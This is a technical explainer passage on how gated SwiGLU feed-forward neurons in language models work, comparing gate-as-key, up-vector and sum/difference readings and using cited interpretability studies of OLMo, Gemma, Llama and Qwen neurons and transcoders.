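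Predicting which neurons will be active also seems to require matching the input against more than one weight vector. To save computation, some methods train a small network to guess the active neurons before the layer runs, then skip the rest. According to *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024), skipping half of the neurons this way reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by almost 10 percent, but the loss was negligible in a version of the model converted to ReLU. The paper conjectures that ReLU only requires guessing the sign of one dot product, while SwiGLU requires guessing the size of a product of two interacting numbers. SwiGLU activations are also less sparse, so wrong guesses do more harm.

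Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights directly. They sorted the neurons of their twelve models by the angles between the input vectors and the down vector, counting two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The table gives the results for OLMo-7B.

| Class | Down vector's direction | Effect when the gate is open | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditional enrichment | along the up vector only | strengthens what it reads along the up vector | 34.7% |
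| conditional depletion | opposite to the up vector only | weakens what it reads along the up vector | 3.5% |
| proportional change | along or opposite to the gate vector only | writes along the gate vector, with sign and size set by the up value | 6.8% |
| enrichment or depletion | aligned with both | strengthens or weakens what it reads | 0.3% |
| orthogonal output | aligned with neither | writes something different from what it reads | 54.6% |

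In all twelve models, conditional enrichment was the most common aligned class in the early-middle layers. In Gerstner and Schütze's illustration of a conditional enrichment neuron, the up and down vectors represent the word "review" and the gate vector represents the prediction of a verb. If the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review".

This neuron's gate vector determines when it acts and its up vector measures what it amplifies, so it doesn't fit the picture of a stored pattern with a fixed value. In real neurons, though, the up and down vectors are rarely close to parallel. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the input contains "Ireland".

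### Double checking

The two input vectors can also represent the same concept while being perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and illustrate it in two dimensions. A gate vector of (1, 0) and an up vector of (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1), so an input that points along (1, 1) matches both.

The next table compares this neuron with one that uses (1, 0) for both vectors.

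| Input | Product with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Product with (1, 0) twice |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 8.57 | 8.57 |
| (3, −3) | −8.57 | 8.57 |
| (−3, 3) | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| (−3, −3) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The neuron with a single direction has a large positive product on both of the first two inputs, while the neuron with two directions has one only on the first. Gerstner and Schütze argue that double checking makes detection more precise because it shrinks the region of inputs with a positive activation. This holds for large positive products, but on (3, −3) the neuron with two directions writes just as strongly with the opposite sign, so it also produces output outside the region it detects.

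They describe three neurons in OLMo-7B as double checking, although only one has nearly perpendicular gate and up vectors. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.48 in the neuron for "well" and 0.50 in the neuron for "these", which are angles of about 60 degrees, and −0.03 in the neuron for "there". The "there" neuron's gate vector resembles "here" and "therein", its up vector resembles "here" and "in", and its largest product is on "here or", just before "there".

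A neuron in layer 4 seems to have a similar division of roles between its gate and up vectors. The gate vector is associated with Boston, and the up vector, with its sign reversed, is associated with Massachusetts. The neuron is active on the word "Massachusetts". Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because it looked interesting and analysed it only briefly, so the example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

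### The sum and difference of the two vectors

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out which input direction a neuron responds to when its activation is large. The gradient of the product with respect to the input is

SiLU′(z) · u · (gate vector) + SiLU(z) · (up vector)

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z and its slope is close to 1. At z = 4, for example, they are 3.93 and 1.05. The gradient is then approximately

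u · (gate vector) + z · (up vector)

In the gradient, u multiplies the gate vector and z multiplies the up vector. The gradient therefore points along the up vector plus the gate vector when u is about equal to z, and along the up vector minus the gate vector when u is about equal to −z. In the second case the product is negative, so moving the input along the gradient brings the product closer to zero, and moving it the opposite way makes the neuron's write stronger.

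The same result follows from writing the product of z and u as a difference of squares:

z · u = ¼ · (z + u)² − ¼ · (z − u)²

Here z + u is the input's dot product with the sum of the gate and up vectors, and z − u is its dot product with the gate vector minus the up vector. On token 3 of the earlier example, z = 3 and u = −4, so z + u = −1 and z − u = 7. This gives z · u = (−1)²/4 − 7²/4 = 0.25 − 12.25 = −12, close to the actual product, SiLU(z) · u ≈ −11.4.

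Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for positive products and one for negative ones. They call the sum of the neuron's up and gate vectors, and the up vector minus the gate vector, its effective encoders. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that positive and negative activations of neuron 12056 in Llama 3.1 8B have different meanings.

The rule depends on the lengths of the two vectors. Multiplying the up vector by 10 and dividing the down vector by 10 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but up plus gate then points almost entirely along the up vector. For perpendicular vectors, scaling both to the same length before adding them removes this dependence. The two effective encoders are perpendicular when the gate and up vectors have equal lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski state that the encoders are nearly perpendicular because the gate and up vectors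 are, but if the up vector is twice as long as a perpendicular gate vector, the cosine between the encoders is 0.6.

In practice the lengths seem similar enough for the rule to work. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and averaged the encoder directions over strong activations. The averages roughly matched the sums and differences.

### What transcoders learn

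Their main evidence comes from transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using many features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature reads the input with one encoder vector and writes the output with one decoder vector. A transcoder that reproduces a gated neuron as a single feature therefore has to use one input direction in place of the neuron's two.

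Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder matches a neuron's up vector plus or minus its gate vector, and its decoder matches the same neuron's down vector, with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through the model, neuron features accounted for from 38 percent of feature activations in Llama 3.2 1B to 83 percent in Gemma 3 27B. They were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

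The match is unlikely to be an accident of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice from different random starting weights, about 9,800 features appeared in both versions, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features.

However, the thresholds are too low to rule out the gate vector alone. If the gate and up vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the gate vector has a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, so a feature that read only the gate vector would pass. Two other observations fit the gate and up vectors together better. In some transcoders, the matching features form a separate group with cosines above about 0.9, which the gate vector alone could not reach. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, most matched neurons had a few features (median two), usually one for each sign. A feature that used only the gate vector couldn't distinguish the signs.

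The two-feature description works best for strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten example texts for each neuron or transcoder feature, then asked it to match new excerpts to them. The model did about equally well on both when shown the examples with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

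They also used 113 tasks to test how well a single neuron or transcoder feature can identify properties such as sentiment or programming language. They split neurons by sign and reported the AUROC.

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder | Tasks won by neurons | Tasks won by transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 | 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 83 | 13 |

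The remaining tasks were ties. The size of the lead is uncertain because the paper also reports a lead of only 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B. The test used the products, so it supports splitting them by sign but doesn't compare the gate vector, the up vector and their sum as descriptions of what activates a neuron.

Neurons did much worse on common word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked whether the text with the highest activation contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the pair for 75.6 percent of transcoder features but no neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 and 0.6 percent, although another type of transcoder reached only 2.6 percent.

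This failure is informative because two input vectors seem well suited to detecting pairs. The gate vector could match "social" in the preceding context while the up vector matches "security", and the product would be large only when both are present. The neurons in these models apparently don't specialise in single pairs, perhaps because common pairs far outnumber neurons. They still scored well as detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.988 in the paper's summary, so a neuron can evidently help to detect a phrase without having that phrase as its key.

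### How often the gate is negative

Shabalin and Piotrowski say negative gates are uncommon in most neurons. This seems to contradict the threshold of 0.515 that Tang and colleagues used for LLaMA-2 70B, which implies that nearly all gates are closed on at least about half of all tokens.

The two statements describe different sets of tokens. Tang and colleagues counted every token in their Wikipedia sample, including those where the neuron's output is close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski discussed activations of large magnitude, using one neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B as an example. A gate can be closed on most tokens and still be open on nearly all the tokens where the product is large.

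Large products with a negative gate are probably rare in LLaMA, because the gate's output can only be slightly negative. They should be even rarer in Gemma, which uses GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17.

### Where the gate-as-key argument fails

The gate vector is a good guide to when a neuron can write strongly. But each key in an ordinary memory has a fixed value, whereas a SwiGLU neuron can either add or subtract its down vector while the gate is open. For example, one of Gerstner and Schütze's proportional change neurons has a gate that opens when the model isn't already predicting "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if the input contains evidence for time-related words, and otherwise suppresses it further. The gate vector alone isn't enough to tell which will happen.

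One could keep the gate-as-key reading by defining the value as u times the down vector. The value would then change with every input, and for conditional enrichment neurons it would be a rough copy of a component of the input. This would make the neuron more like an adjustable amplifier than a stored association.

A high gate output also doesn't mean that the neuron is mainly responding to the gate vector. On token 1 of the earlier example, z is 4 and u is 0.1. If the gate and up vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, moving the input slightly along the up vector changes the product almost 40 times as much as moving it equally far along the gate vector, because the gate is already open and u is small.

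Treating the up vector as the key accounts for this sensitivity and describes what conditional enrichment neurons amplify. It also fits Yin and Li's results before further training. But it doesn't explain why a neuron writes almost nothing when the gate is closed, even if the up value is high, and it makes the choice between a pattern and its opposite arbitrary.

The sum and difference of the gate and up vectors describe strong writes better than either vector alone. They are less useful when z and u differ greatly in size, as on token 1, and the approximation behind them fails when z is negative. At z = −1.28, for example, the slope of SiLU is zero, so a small change along the gate vector has almost no effect. The neuron then responds only to the up vector, with the sign reversed.
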